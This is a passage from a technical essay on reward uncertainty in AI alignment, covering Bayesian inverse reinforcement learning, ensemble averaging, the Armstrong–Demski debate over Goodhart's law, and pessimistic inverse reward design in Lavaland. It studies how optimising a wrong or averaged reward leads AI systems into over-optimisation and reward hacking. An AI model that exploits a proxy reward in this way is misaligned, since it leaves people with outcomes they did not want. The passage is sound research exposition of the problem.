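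Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem in terms of loss, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward. If the losses in different states are added up, minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the average value, because the best attainable value doesn't depend on the policy chosen. They extend the claim to other norms, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose there are two independent choices, each with a loss of 10 if wrong, and two equally likely reward functions that disagree about both. A policy that follows one function for both choices is wrong about both half the time, for an average Euclidean loss of 7.1 (half of √200). A policy that follows a different function for each choice is always wrong about exactly one, for a loss of 10. The two policies are equally good under the mean reward.

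The identity is convenient as well as limiting, since it replaces a hard search over policies with one average and one ordinary planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir computed the average by sampling reward functions from the posterior with a random walk. They tested the method in randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect simulated expert. It recovered the rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell and produced better policies. This supports averaging only indirectly, because the new method also allowed for mistakes by the expert, which may explain some of the gain.

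An alternative is to keep only the most probable reward function, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Choi and Kim (2011) did this in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and showed that most earlier algorithms in the field fit the same pattern. Ramachandran and Amir had preferred the mean because a posterior over rewards often has several peaks, and the highest may represent little of the total probability. For example, if one candidate with a probability of 40% gives an answer 2 points and six others with 10% each give it −3, the answer scores 2 under the MAP estimate and −1 under the mean.

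### Shrinkage and cancellation

If averaging amounts to optimising one reward function, any benefit must come from the ways in which r̄ differs from the usual maximum-likelihood estimate. One difference is that the posterior mean pulls poorly supported estimates towards the prior. Suppose that the prior for an answer's true reward is normal with mean m and variance τ², and that the data yield an estimate v with a normal error of variance s². The posterior mean is then

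(s² · m + τ² · v) / (τ² + s²)

Let the prior mean be 0 and the prior variance 1. Equal error variances would leave the ranking unchanged, as before. But suppose one answer has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1, and another has an estimate of 5 with an error variance of 9. Their posterior means are 1.5 and 0.5, so the choice switches from the second answer to the first. The second would need an estimate above 15 to win.

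Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of shrinkage as the remedy for the optimizer's curse and called it "disciplined skepticism". *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes their advice to rank alternatives by posterior means instead of raw estimates. In the earlier batch of 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar answers, a system that chose by posterior mean would nearly always take a familiar answer and obtain about 2.7, roughly twice what choosing by raw score gave. The expected disappointment would be zero, because the posterior mean already accounts for the luck in a high score.

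This result depends on the variances and the prior. If a modeller wrongly took the error variance of the second answer to be 1 instead of 9, its estimate of 5 would shrink only to 2.5, and the second answer would win again. With the correct variances but a prior mean of 4, the first answer's estimate becomes 3.5 and the second's 4.1, so the poorly supported answer wins because the modeller expected unknown answers to be good. Averaging moves doubtful estimates towards the prior mean, so it is cautious only if the modeller expected modest rewards.

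The other difference concerns features whose value could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot whose designer wrote its reward with only dirt, grass and a target in mind. When the robot later meets lava, the reward for it could be anything, because every possible value would have led to the same behaviour during testing. Suppose the posterior gives lava +10 or −10 per step with equal probability. A point estimate might have settled on +10 and sent the robot looking for lava. The mean is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward won't seek out lava but will cross it to save a few steps. If the odds were 55 to 45 that lava is bad, the mean would be −1, and the robot would avoid lava at least where crossing it saved very little.

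Averaging does better when people know the direction of a feature's value and are unsure only of its size. In the content recommender from the previous section, optimising only the first two of the four attributes gave a total of 14.1, against a possible 20. If the modeller instead includes the other two with uncertain positive weights whose mean is 0.5, half the correct value, maximising the mean reward gives about 6.3 of each of the first two attributes and 3.2 of each of the others, for a total of 19. This rough guess recovers more than four fifths of the loss, but the modeller has to identify the missing attributes first.

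### Five reward models and three answers

Developers often approximate the posterior with an ensemble and weight its members equally. The table shows five reward models' scores for three answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

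A developer who had trained only the first model would choose C, because that model scores C far higher than any of the other four models does. C has the lowest mean score across the five. Averaging handles large mistakes well when only one model makes them. This protection is limited, because C would have had the highest mean if the first model had scored it above 5.5.

B has the highest mean, but the models disagree sharply about it. Three of them score it at 2 or more and two score it below zero, while all five score A at about 1. If each model is equally likely to be right, choosing B over A gains 0.2 points on average and carries a 40% chance of a negative reward. Someone who accepts the principle of maximum expected utility and regards these scores as real utilities should choose B. Methods that lower an option's score when the models disagree would choose A.

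A KL penalty makes the choice less abrupt. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often and β = 1, optimising the first model alone gives C 71% of the time. Optimising the mean gives B 39%, A 32% and C 29%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises B's share under the mean to 84%, even though the models disagree about B.

### The need for a common scale

Averaging several reward functions makes sense only if a point is worth the same in each. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to each function, but this does no harm. Adding 100 to all of the fifth model's scores would raise every mean by 20 and leave the ranking unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same observation about shifting the features on which a reward depends, and warn that it does not hold for cautious planning.

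Multiplying one model's scores by a positive constant only changes its units, but it can change which answer has the highest mean. If the fifth model's scores were ten times as large, its ranking of the answers would be the same, but the means would become 2.8 for A, −0.6 for B and about 1.3 for C, so the choice would switch from B to A.

Decision theory does not help with this. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* explains that the axioms determine a utility function only up to an added constant and a positive factor. The factor is irrelevant when there is only one function, but it acts as an extra weight when averaging over several. Boutilier therefore warned that decisions based on expected expected utility are sensitive to exactly how the utility functions are represented.

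One response is to normalise every candidate by a fixed rule, but there are many such rules. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents people's values as weights on the features of an outcome and uses two normalisations, one that makes the weights sum to 1 and one that makes their squares sum to 1. The two are equivalent for a single person's utility, but an average over several utilities can depend on which is used. Suppose two candidates are equally likely, one that puts all its weight on the first feature and one that weights two features equally. Under the first rule the average weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so giving up a unit of the first feature is worthwhile for more than 3 units of the second. Under the second rule they are about 0.85 and 0.35, so about 2.4 units are enough. A policy that gives up one unit of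 the first feature for 2.7 units of the second is therefore a loss under the first rule and an improvement under the second.

The difficulty is worst when the candidates come from different moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) begins with a sum of the theories' values, each weighted by the theory's credence, which ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight. The paper also casts doubt on whether utilitarianism and deontology have a common scale at all. It follows the philosopher William MacAskill in averaging only comparable theories, so it needs another procedure to decide between the rest.

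Reward models learned from comparisons are in a better position, because the Bradley–Terry model ties the size of a reward gap to how consistently people choose one answer over another. A gap of 2 always means an 88% chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer. Suppose the correctness function has a probability of 90% and gives correct answers 2 points, while a variant of the length function has a probability of 10% and gives long answers 20. A long wrong answer then has a mean reward of 2.0 and beats a short correct one, which has 1.8. But a gap of 20 implies that people choose the longer answer in all but about two cases in a billion, so the variant would be practically eliminated if someone chose a short correct answer over a long wrong one even once.

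This safeguard works only where the data contain such a choice. It can also measure the wrong thing, since someone can be perfectly consistent about a trivial preference and hesitant about an important one. An ensemble member that trained for longer may also have wider gaps, and so carry more weight for no good reason.

### Reward centroids in inverse reinforcement learning

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) applies averaging to a case where the data barely constrain the reward. An expert's behaviour is known in one environment, and a system must act in another, perhaps with different dynamics or extra constraints. Infinitely many reward functions explain the expert's behaviour equally well, but they imply different behaviour in the new environment.

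Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they choose among these functions. Some pick any function that fits, which works only by luck. Others guard against the worst candidate, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli favour minimising the average loss, and prove that this amounts to planning with the weighted mean of the candidate rewards, even when the new environment limits costs.

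An average over equally good explanations depends heavily on the prior. The usual prior draws a reward for every state and action uniformly between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others before any data are observed. They instead limit how large the value of a state can be and how much worse an action can be than the best one. Every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be optimal in the expert's environment, though not necessarily in the new one.

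With this prior the mean reward, which they call the *centroid*, has a simple formula that needs no sampling. Up to rescaling, it takes these values for three models of how the expert acts:

- If the expert always takes a best action, the centroid is 1 for the action taken in each visited state and 0 for the alternatives.
- If the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, it is log π_E(a | s), where π_E(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.
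- If the expert chooses better actions exponentially more often, as Ramachandran and Amir assumed, it is the logarithm of π_E(a | s) divided by the probability of the expert's favourite action in that state.

For an expert who goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, the second formula gives −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, and the third gives 0 and −1.39. In the deterministic case, if the expert passes through ten states and reaches each of them in at least a tenth of the demonstrations, 53 sufficiently long demonstrations are enough to give an exact centroid with 95% confidence.

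All three centroids reward the system for doing what the expert did, so averaging over nearly total ignorance leads back to imitation, which is close to staying near trusted behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a ten-by-ten grid show a weakness of this. They reversed the arrow actions in the new environment, so that "right" moved the system left, and the resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. That would be right if the expert had cared about the action itself. But the expert may have been trying to get somewhere, in which case the system should have pressed the opposite arrow, and averaging gives no extra weight to that possibility. The method also works only for environments small enough to list every state.

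### When the mean reward is not enough

The identity assumes that the posterior stays fixed while the policy runs. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) gives an example of how averaging behaves with and without this assumption. The example has two equally likely reward functions and three actions, which are staying put and two ways of switching. Staying earns 0 under both functions. One switch earns 1 under the first function and −2 under the second, and the other earns the reverse. Each switch averages −0.5, so the best fixed policy is always to stay, even though staying is not the best action under either function.

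Now suppose that the system observes the reward after each action and has ten steps. It can try one switch, with an expected reward of -0.5, and then earn 1 on each of the remaining nine steps because the first reward shows which switch is right. Its expected total is 8.5, compared with 0 for staying.

To act optimally, a system that can learn must therefore plan over its own future beliefs as well as the state of the world. *EUBRL* (2025) describes this as a decision problem in which each state combines a physical state and a belief. There are usually too many combinations to solve the problem exactly, so the method repeatedly solves it for the current posterior mean and updates the posterior in between. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) combines this kind of planning with a posterior over rewards inferred from an expert. It addresses cases where the expert could see more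 than the system can, and so never demonstrated the information-gathering the system needs.

Asking a person has a similar effect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares three options for a machine: acting at once, doing nothing or deferring to a human. With a normal posterior, the expected value of acting or of doing nothing is the posterior mean, while the value of deferring also includes a term that depends on the variances.

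The identity also fails when the objective is not linear in the reward. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies a function U to the expected return under each candidate model before averaging. Only the mean matters if U is linear, but if U is concave, disagreement between the candidates about a policy's return lowers its score.

A curve that bends the other way makes uncertainty attractive, and it can enter by a route that looks like ordinary Bayesian averaging. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the exponential weights exp(r/β) in the formula for the optimal policy and average those instead of the rewards. An answer's effective reward becomes

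β · log E[exp(r/β)]

which for a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ² equals μ + σ²/(2β). For the three answers in the table, with β = 1, the effective rewards are about 1.0 for A, 2.1 for B and 2.5 for C. The top choice is C again, since one enthusiastic model dominates an average of exponentials. Hahami and colleagues call this branch optimistic and recommend its mirror image against reward hacking.

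A non-linear objective can also produce varied behaviour, which *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* presents as a rational response to not knowing what someone wants. The method, called ROSA, draws n answers from the policy, scores the set by its best member under each candidate reward function, and then averages over the functions. Suppose a user wants a short explanation with probability 75% and a long one with probability 25%, and gets 1 point for the right length. The mean reward is 0.75 for short and 0.25 for long, so the standard optimum is always to answer briefly. With two draws per request, the ROSA objective is

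0.75 · (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25 · (1 − p²)

where p is the probability of a short answer. This is largest at p = 0.75, where at least one of the two answers has the right length 81% of the time. Larger sets push the optimum towards an even split: with three draws, p falls to about 0.63. If all the candidate functions are equally likely and each favours a different answer, the optimum gives those answers equal shares for any n of at least 2.

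The gain exists only if someone can pick the better answer from the set. A user who received only one answer from the 75–25 policy would get the right length 62.5% of the time, which is worse than always answering briefly.

The paper's experiments show how poorly training on the average reward can serve conflicting preferences. In one, a small model generated integers under two exactly opposite reward functions. One rewarded numbers with the same parity as the last number in the prompt, and the other rewarded the opposite parity. The mean reward was zero everywhere, so ordinary training left the model unchanged. After training with ROSA, it gave both kinds of answer, each about half the time. In another experiment, four reward functions favoured correct solutions to mathematics problems in four different length ranges. Ordinary training on their average produced mostly solutions of 400 to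 1,600 characters, while training with ROSA produced solutions in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy.

A third experiment tested judges who could be wrong, rather than judges with different tastes. Each of eight judges rewarded a particular answer to a mathematics problem, but only six, three or one of them had the correct answer, and the system didn't know which. ROSA held up better than training on the average reward or either of two pessimistic rules. The test on problems from a new competition used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. That measure suits a method trained to produce at least one good answer in a set, so the result is weaker evidence about systems that get only one attempt.

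## The dispute over whether averaging is enough

Maximising expected reward under a fixed posterior means optimising one function, the posterior mean reward. Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski, two AI alignment researchers, disagreed about whether this can prevent over-optimisation in an exchange on the forum LessWrong between 2018 and 2021. Both call the problem *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it. Armstrong holds that averaging goes wrong when designers leave out things they know about human values, and that including this knowledge makes the average cautious. Demski doubts that anyone can write down a distribution accurate enough to withstand very strong optimisation.

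### When backing one guess is the best policy

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) describes a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn it can move one square or stay put. One candidate reward function gives it 1 point for every turn on the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and will never learn more about which is correct. If it maximises the average reward, it goes to the left square and stays there forever, which looks like a clear case of over-optimisation.

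Armstrong argues that staying on the left is the best policy available. Shuttling between the two ends spends every second turn on the middle square, so it earns only 0.25 points per turn under either function, while staying on the left earns 0.501 on average. Even someone who cared only about the right square could accept the rule in advance, because before knowing which function would turn out more probable, they would have an even chance of getting everything they wanted.

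The margin is much smaller against a compromise that switches sides only once. A robot that spent the first half of a long run on the left and the second half on the right would earn almost 0.5 points per turn whichever function was correct. It would give up about 0.001 points per turn on average but avoid the risk of earning nothing, so anyone even slightly averse to total failure would prefer it.

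Armstrong argues that people do have such an aversion, because their real preferences have diminishing returns, and that the example feels wrong because its reward functions leave this out. He therefore changes the functions so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). After 100 turns on the left, another is worth 0.18 points. Even if the left function had a probability of 90%, after about 3,000 turns on the left, a first turn on the right would be worth more on average than another on the left. With these functions, the best policy keeps returning to both squares as long as neither function has zero probability.

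Averaging can also lead the robot to compromise when there are no diminishing returns. Suppose an extra square is worth 0.7 under the left function and 0.5 under the right one. Its average is 0.60, so the robot goes there instead of to the left square. But the robot would also choose a square worth 1.5 under the left function and −0.1 under the right one, which averages 0.70, even though going there does harm if the right function is correct.

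Armstrong concludes from these cases that people need not worry too much about averaging if four conditions hold. The system must use the mean of the candidates instead of the most probable one. The candidates must share a common scale, and they must reflect any diminishing returns. The ideal function must be among the candidates, and its probability must not be unfairly reduced. Armstrong considers this last condition the hardest to meet. The researcher Rohin Shah added in a comment that the robot example rules out learning, and that committing to one guess is almost always worse when the system could find out more.

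### Writing known structure into the candidates

Armstrong had worked through a larger case in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). A system can raise any of 1,005 variables, all of which start at zero. It knows that people care about five particular variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has 1,000 units to invest, and investing x units in a variable raises it to √x.

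As with the content recommender, giving the uncertain variables some weight helps. The 105 variables that matter add up to about 122 if the system maximises their expected total, compared with about 71 if it invests only in the five known ones.

Armstrong then made some of the uncertain variables much harder to raise. Averaging left those close to zero, which he still thought too risky because people may lose a great deal if one important thing is missing. So he had each candidate function score an outcome by the lowest of the 105 variables that mattered under that candidate. With 40 of the harder variables, there is a 99% chance that people care about at least one, and the best policy raises all 1,005 variables to the same level. The system still maximises an average, but the functions being averaged make it cautious.

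This kind of caution wastes resources. Without the harder variables, the system would raise everything to about 1 and use 90% of its budget on 900 variables that nobody cares about. If it knew which 100 mattered, it could raise all 105 to about 3.1. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, raised a similar concern in the comments on Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). A system that never resolved its uncertainty might waste vast resources on values people do not hold, and might obstruct their efforts to work out what they do value. Armstrong answered that a known loss can be worth accepting to avoid a likely failure, especially if human values have diminishing returns.

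In 2021 Armstrong proposed a more general form, which sorts everything people might care about into three sets:

- *goods*, which trade off against each other roughly one for one;
- *necessary conditions*, such as the existence of conscious minds, without which the goods are worth nothing;
- *possible disasters*, such as suffering, where the harm grows exponentially as a variable falls below zero.

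The system knows how many members of each set really matter, but not which ones. Each candidate function picks out one possible selection and scores an outcome as

(sum of the goods that matter) × (1 if every real condition holds, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over the real disasters)

where v is the level of a disaster variable. The system then averages over all possible selections.

Suppose, for example, that five of ten possible goods matter, two of five possible conditions are necessary, and one of ten possible disasters is real. At first every good is at 10, every condition holds and every disaster variable is at 0. The score is 50 − 1 = 49, whichever goods, conditions and disaster those are. The table compares this starting point with three ways of getting more of the goods.

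| Plan | Level of each good | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10 | 49 |
| Give up one possible condition | 15 | 44 |
| Give up one possible condition | 20 | 59 |
| Let one possible disaster fall to −7 | 15 | −36 |

A system that counted only the goods would prefer every alternative to the first plan. A system that maximised the average reward would not give up a condition for 50% more goods, because there is a 40% chance that the condition was necessary and that giving it up would lose everything. It would give up the condition for twice as many goods. In the last plan, the disaster variable has only a 10% chance of mattering, but the penalty if it does is about 1,097 points, so each good would have to reach about 32 before that plan beat doing nothing.

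Armstrong claims that getting the proportions somewhat wrong is tolerable, because such errors only multiply parts of the score by a constant. They are less serious than leaving a variable out, which gives the system no reason to protect it, but a wrong proportion can still change a decision. If the designer had thought that only one of the five conditions was necessary, the second plan would have scored 59, and the system would have taken a 40% risk of losing everything while estimating that risk at 20%. Armstrong also concedes that over-optimisation returns if a key variable is missing or in the wrong set.

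### Why a mixture of wrong functions might be no safer

Demski (2019) observes in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a slightly wrong reward function becomes dangerous under strong optimisation. A weighted average of slightly wrong functions is also slightly wrong. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation, but he sees no reason to think it would not eventually fail about as badly.

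One reply is that averaging makes a system hedge, because an action that is terrible under one candidate gets a lower average score. Demski considers this incentive weak. The system will still do something terrible under one candidate if that brings a moderate gain under many others. A candidate's weight sets only the rate at which the system trades that candidate's score against the rest, so a weight of 30% does not reserve 30% of the resources for it.

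His argument about weights makes this more precise. Suppose every candidate scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and the true reward has weight w. The best plan for the true reward averages at least w. A plan that scores 0 under the true reward but 1 under every other candidate averages 1 − w. If w is below 0.5, averaging can choose the second plan, which leaves the true reward at its minimum. If w is above 0.5, the true reward under the chosen plan must be at least (2w − 1)/w. This lower bound is about 0.33 when w is 0.6 and 0.86 when w is 0.88, the weight the correctness function had after one informative choice in the example of the two presidents.

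The true reward function could easily have a weight below one half. Armstrong himself warns that learning methods tend to favour simple functions, while the ideal function is probably complicated. If a method halves a function's prior probability for every extra bit in its description, a function that needs ten more bits than a rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. If both predict the data equally well, more of the same data won't close the gap.

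Demski illustrates the lack of hedging with a system that is equally unsure whether to make paperclips or staples and has enough metal for 100 of either. Making only paperclips, only staples or any mixture of the two gives an average score of 50, so the system has no reason to divide the metal evenly. It might design a "stapleclip" that works as both. If each stapleclip uses 1.5 times as much metal, the system can make about 67, and each counts under both functions, for an average of about 67. But if each uses 2.5 times as much, it can make only 40, and it would do better to gamble on one product and ignore the other possibility.

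#### Steep losses and overlap between candidates

Armstrong replied that the argument about weights assumes a true reward that is roughly linear in resources. If the true reward instead falls steeply when something important is missing, the system will usually provide at least some of it. In the paperclip example, suppose each candidate's score is the square root of the number of its item made. Making 50 of each then averages 7.1, compared with 5 for making only paperclips. With paperclips at 60% and staples at 40%, the best division is about 69 to 31. Diminishing returns therefore restore the hedging that the linear case lacked, provided the designer includes them in the candidates.

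Demski was reluctant to assume anything about resources and preferred to argue from how systems learn. Candidates with substantial weight have all fitted the same data, so they should agree on a good deal, and it should be hard to satisfy most of them while completely failing one. He raised this against his own worst case. Suppose again that the true reward has a weight of 40%, and that a familiar plan scores 0.8 under every candidate. An unusual plan that scores 0 under the true reward and 1 under the rest averages only 0.6, so averaging selects the familiar plan.

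He doubted that such overlap would be enough under strong optimisation. Candidates fitted to the same judgements give similar scores to plans like those people have judged, but may differ widely on unfamiliar ones, and there are far more unfamiliar plans to search through. If scores have no upper limit, the search may find a plan that is worthless under the true reward but scores 1.5 under the other candidates. Its average is 0.9, so the system chooses it. The candidates that score it low are still in the mixture, but the high scores outweigh theirs. Another commenter expected the system to ask people about any plan that scored very low under a plausible candidate. Demski answered that a system would not spend unlimited resources on getting answers, and would at some point optimise whatever mixture remained.

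As an alternative to the average, Demski mentioned a weighted product, which raises each candidate's score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A score of zero under any candidate makes the product zero. Even if the unusual plan scored 0.01 under the true reward instead of 0, its product would be only about 0.2, against 0.8 for the familiar plan. He expected this rule to have its own problems and offered it only to show that decision theory does not require sacrificing a candidate.

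The weighted product is closer to Armstrong's position than it looks, because its logarithm is the weighted average of the logarithms of the scores. Maximising it therefore means averaging candidates whose losses become extremely steep as their scores approach zero. Both men's remedies depend on the shape of the functions being averaged, but the two disagree about whether designers know enough about human values to choose that shape.

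### A true reward outside the candidate set

The guarantees of Bayesian methods often depend on *realizability*, the assumption that at least one of the candidates is correct. Demski thinks this is unrealistic because people are a small part of the world, and the world is far more complicated than any distribution they can write down. He also questions whether people have a true reward function at all. In the weight argument, they do have one and it is among the candidates, which makes the case a favourable one for averaging.

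Without realizability, meaning that none of the candidate hypotheses is true, the posterior may never settle. Suppose someone chooses the longer of two answers half the time, but the system has only two candidates, one giving that choice a probability of 75% and the other 25%. Each choice of a longer answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by three, and each choice of a shorter one divides them by three. After 100 choices, a split of 55 to 45 would be ordinary and would put those odds at about 59,000 to 1. A later run of choices for the shorter answer could reverse them. At any given moment, the system would probably be almost certain of one of two false hypotheses.

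Armstrong agreed that averaging needs realizability and said that his own approach met this requirement by definition. He was working on a procedure that combines a person's partial and sometimes conflicting preferences, including preferences about preferences, into one function. He defined the right reward function as whatever this procedure produces. The set of candidates must be very large, but it contains the correct one once the designers have chosen the assumptions that connect observations to values. He added that designers don't need to foresee every problem, as long as what they specify will detect problems when they arise.

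This reply makes the mathematics consistent but moves the risk into the procedure: if the procedure leaves out something people care about, the system's beliefs will be correct but about the wrong target. Demski suspected that planning for realizability to fail would lead to a more robust procedure, partly because humans "don't really have a utility function, not exactly". Armstrong had already conceded that there may be human uncertainty that no model available to the system could include.

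A team at AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, later examined the problem in a simpler setting. *AISC team report* (2023) confirms that choosing by posterior mean leads to no expected disappointment if the distribution is correct. In one of its examples, the size of the error in the estimated reward varies between actions, and an extremely high estimate usually means that the error is large. The average true reward therefore falls back towards the prior mean as the estimate becomes extreme, so the best action is one with a moderately high estimate.

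In practice a system has only an approximation to the right distribution, so the posterior mean computed from it is also a proxy. The report describes this as a second level of Goodhart's law. In a simulated example, some actions had reliable estimates and others did not, and a system that couldn't tell them apart again tended to choose the unreliable ones. Adding a distribution over possible distributions would only create a third level. The team still hoped that averaging would reduce the damage, since the remaining gap should be smaller than the original one.

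### Calibration

A system's estimates are *calibrated* if they are right on average at every level, so that outcomes it values at 0.8, for instance, are worth 0.8 on average. In this post, Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning cures the optimizer's curse. A Bayesian system's expected disappointment is zero under its own prior, but if that prior is wrong, its estimates can stay too high even after many observations.

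In Demski's example, outcomes that a system values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower all such estimates, and its preferred options might then have estimates of about 0.989. A Bayesian system may be unable to make this correction, because its hypotheses are about the world and may not include the rule that its highest estimates are too high. Some calibrated methods are not Bayesian. Demski cites logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

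Armstrong had a partial answer in his example of a robot that must cross a room full of objects. The robot loses 1 point for each turn it takes and 10 for crushing something that people value. People first tell it that they value one type of object in twelve. They raise this to one in nine after some breakages, and to one in six when reminded that they have underestimated before, but with hindsight they value one in three. The robot can see that they keep underestimating and use one in three itself. Avoiding an object is then worth a detour of up to three turns, instead of the one turn justified at one in six.

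Demski saw this as something like calibration, and it partly answers his objection. It works because the robot has a hypothesis about people's overconfidence and keeps receiving evidence about it. Armstrong acknowledged that a real system would also have to discover kinds of uncertainty that nobody had thought to model. Calibration also comes from experience, so it gives little protection against kinds of extreme estimates that the system has rarely encountered.

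### The case against the minimum, and the landmines

If averaging can sacrifice one candidate to the others, one remedy is to judge each plan by its lowest score under any candidate. Armstrong argued against this rule in 2021. In the example with ten goods and five conditions, the rule would reject any plan that gave up a possible condition, however large the gain. He imagines a trillion trillion possible conditions, only one of which is necessary, and the rule would treat losing any one of them as losing everything.

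A system that maximises the minimum can also behave recklessly. Suppose that one of the five possible conditions has already failed. Under the worst candidate, that condition was necessary, so the goods are already worth nothing. The system would therefore give up almost all of them for a one-in-a-billion chance of restoring the condition. Under the average, the goods are still worth 30 points, and that chance is worth 20 billionths of a point.

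Armstrong argues more broadly that any good reason for using a minimum is also a reason to improve the average. If someone can say what goes wrong with the average, designers can ask how bad that would be and how much they would give up to avoid it, then build the answer into the candidate reward functions. He says the argument is not fully proven. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, supports part of it. If there are finitely many candidates and policies may randomise, the policy with the best worst case also maximises the weighted average for some choice of weights.

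A reader objected, giving the example of a vehicle crossing a minefield that an opponent has laid. The driver can't predict where the mines are, but knows that the opponent wants the vehicle to hit one. In a minimal version there are two paths and one mine, which explodes half the time when a vehicle drives over it. If the driver thinks there is a 55% chance that the mine is on the left path, minimising the average risk means always going right. An opponent who works this out will put the mine on the right, and the chance of an explosion will be 50%. If the driver tosses a coin to choose the path, the chance is 25% wherever the mine is.

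The minimax theorem does not remove this difficulty. It supplies even odds for the two paths, under which always going left, always going right and tossing a coin all carry the same average risk of 25%. Averaging therefore allows the coin toss but gives no reason to prefer it, whereas maximising the minimum selects it. If a designer instead modelled how the opponent responds to the driver's policy, the average would favour the coin toss, as Armstrong's claim suggests. But the probabilities would then depend on the policy, so the system would no longer be maximising a fixed mean reward.

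Demski makes the same point about opponents in general and accepts that such game-theoretic reasoning is compatible with Bayesian thinking. He objects that the simple case for averaging leaves this reasoning out. A powerful search for good plans might itself produce an opponent, in the form of a process with its own aims. Anyone who wants a guarantee that holds in every case is also, in effect, planning against an opponent who picks the worst case. He cites quantilisation, which chooses at random among the better of the actions a trusted source might take, as a method that any full solution should be able to explain. It appeals to him because it permits stronger optimisation only as certainty about the reward increases.

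### The assumption that divides them

Armstrong and Demski both accept that maximising expected reward would be the best strategy if the distribution were right, and that averaging over badly chosen candidates can be disastrous. Both think that adding knowledge about the structure of human values reduces the danger, though Armstrong wrote in his reply to Demski that it was "not clear whether it can be completely resolved".

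Armstrong and Demski disagree about how accurate the distribution has to be. Armstrong's examples assume that designers can list what might matter and say roughly how each item matters. If they can, moderate errors in the weights should do only moderate harm. Demski expects a strong enough search to find whatever the list leaves out. He thinks that unless the distribution is perfect, representing uncertainty justifies only limited optimisation.

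## The second answer: lower the reward where it is uncertain

Averaging gives two responses the same score if their mean rewards are equal, however much the candidate reward functions disagree about one of them. The second answer is *pessimism*, which lowers the estimated reward wherever the estimate is uncertain. This gives up some expected reward in order to rely less on estimates that may be wrong.

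### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed an early version for rewards that a designer writes by hand. They call the task of inferring the intended reward from the written one *inverse reward design*, and they treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer chose that reward because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, so it carries no information about things those environments lacked.

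Suppose that a robot's route has a list of features φ, such as its numbers of steps on dirt, grass and lava, and that the true reward is the weighted sum w · φ. The designer writes down proxy weights w̃. A robot that follows this proxy in the training environment produces the features φ̃ on average. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward:

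P(w̃ | w) = exp(α w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here α measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy she might have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(α w · φ̃) / Z(w)

For example, suppose the designer had only two proxies to choose from. In training, one sends the robot over ten squares of dirt and the other over ten squares of grass, and she chooses the first. With α = 1, she had a 73% chance of making this choice if dirt is really worth 0.1 per step and grass nothing, and a 27% chance if the values are the other way round. With equal priors, the posterior odds that dirt is the valuable one are therefore 73 to 27. With α = 5, they are more than 99 to 1.

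Training contains no lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and Z(w) and has no effect on these figures. The robot's uncertainty about dirt therefore ends up fairly low, while its uncertainty about lava is unchanged.

Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other uses a formula from inverse reinforcement learning, and in effect treats the proxy as α demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training.

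### Planning against the worst candidate in Lavaland

Planning with the posterior mean would discard the uncertainty that this inference recovers. The robot instead draws a set of weight vectors from the posterior and chooses the route ξ that does best under the worst of them, which means maximising

min over sampled w of w · φ(ξ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose this rule for its simplicity and left a comparison with other cautious rules to later work. They tested it in a simulated grid called Lavaland, where the robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava. There were four versions:

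- The robot could recognise lava, but the designer had given no thought to its weight.
- The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On lava, one reported grass and the other reported the target.
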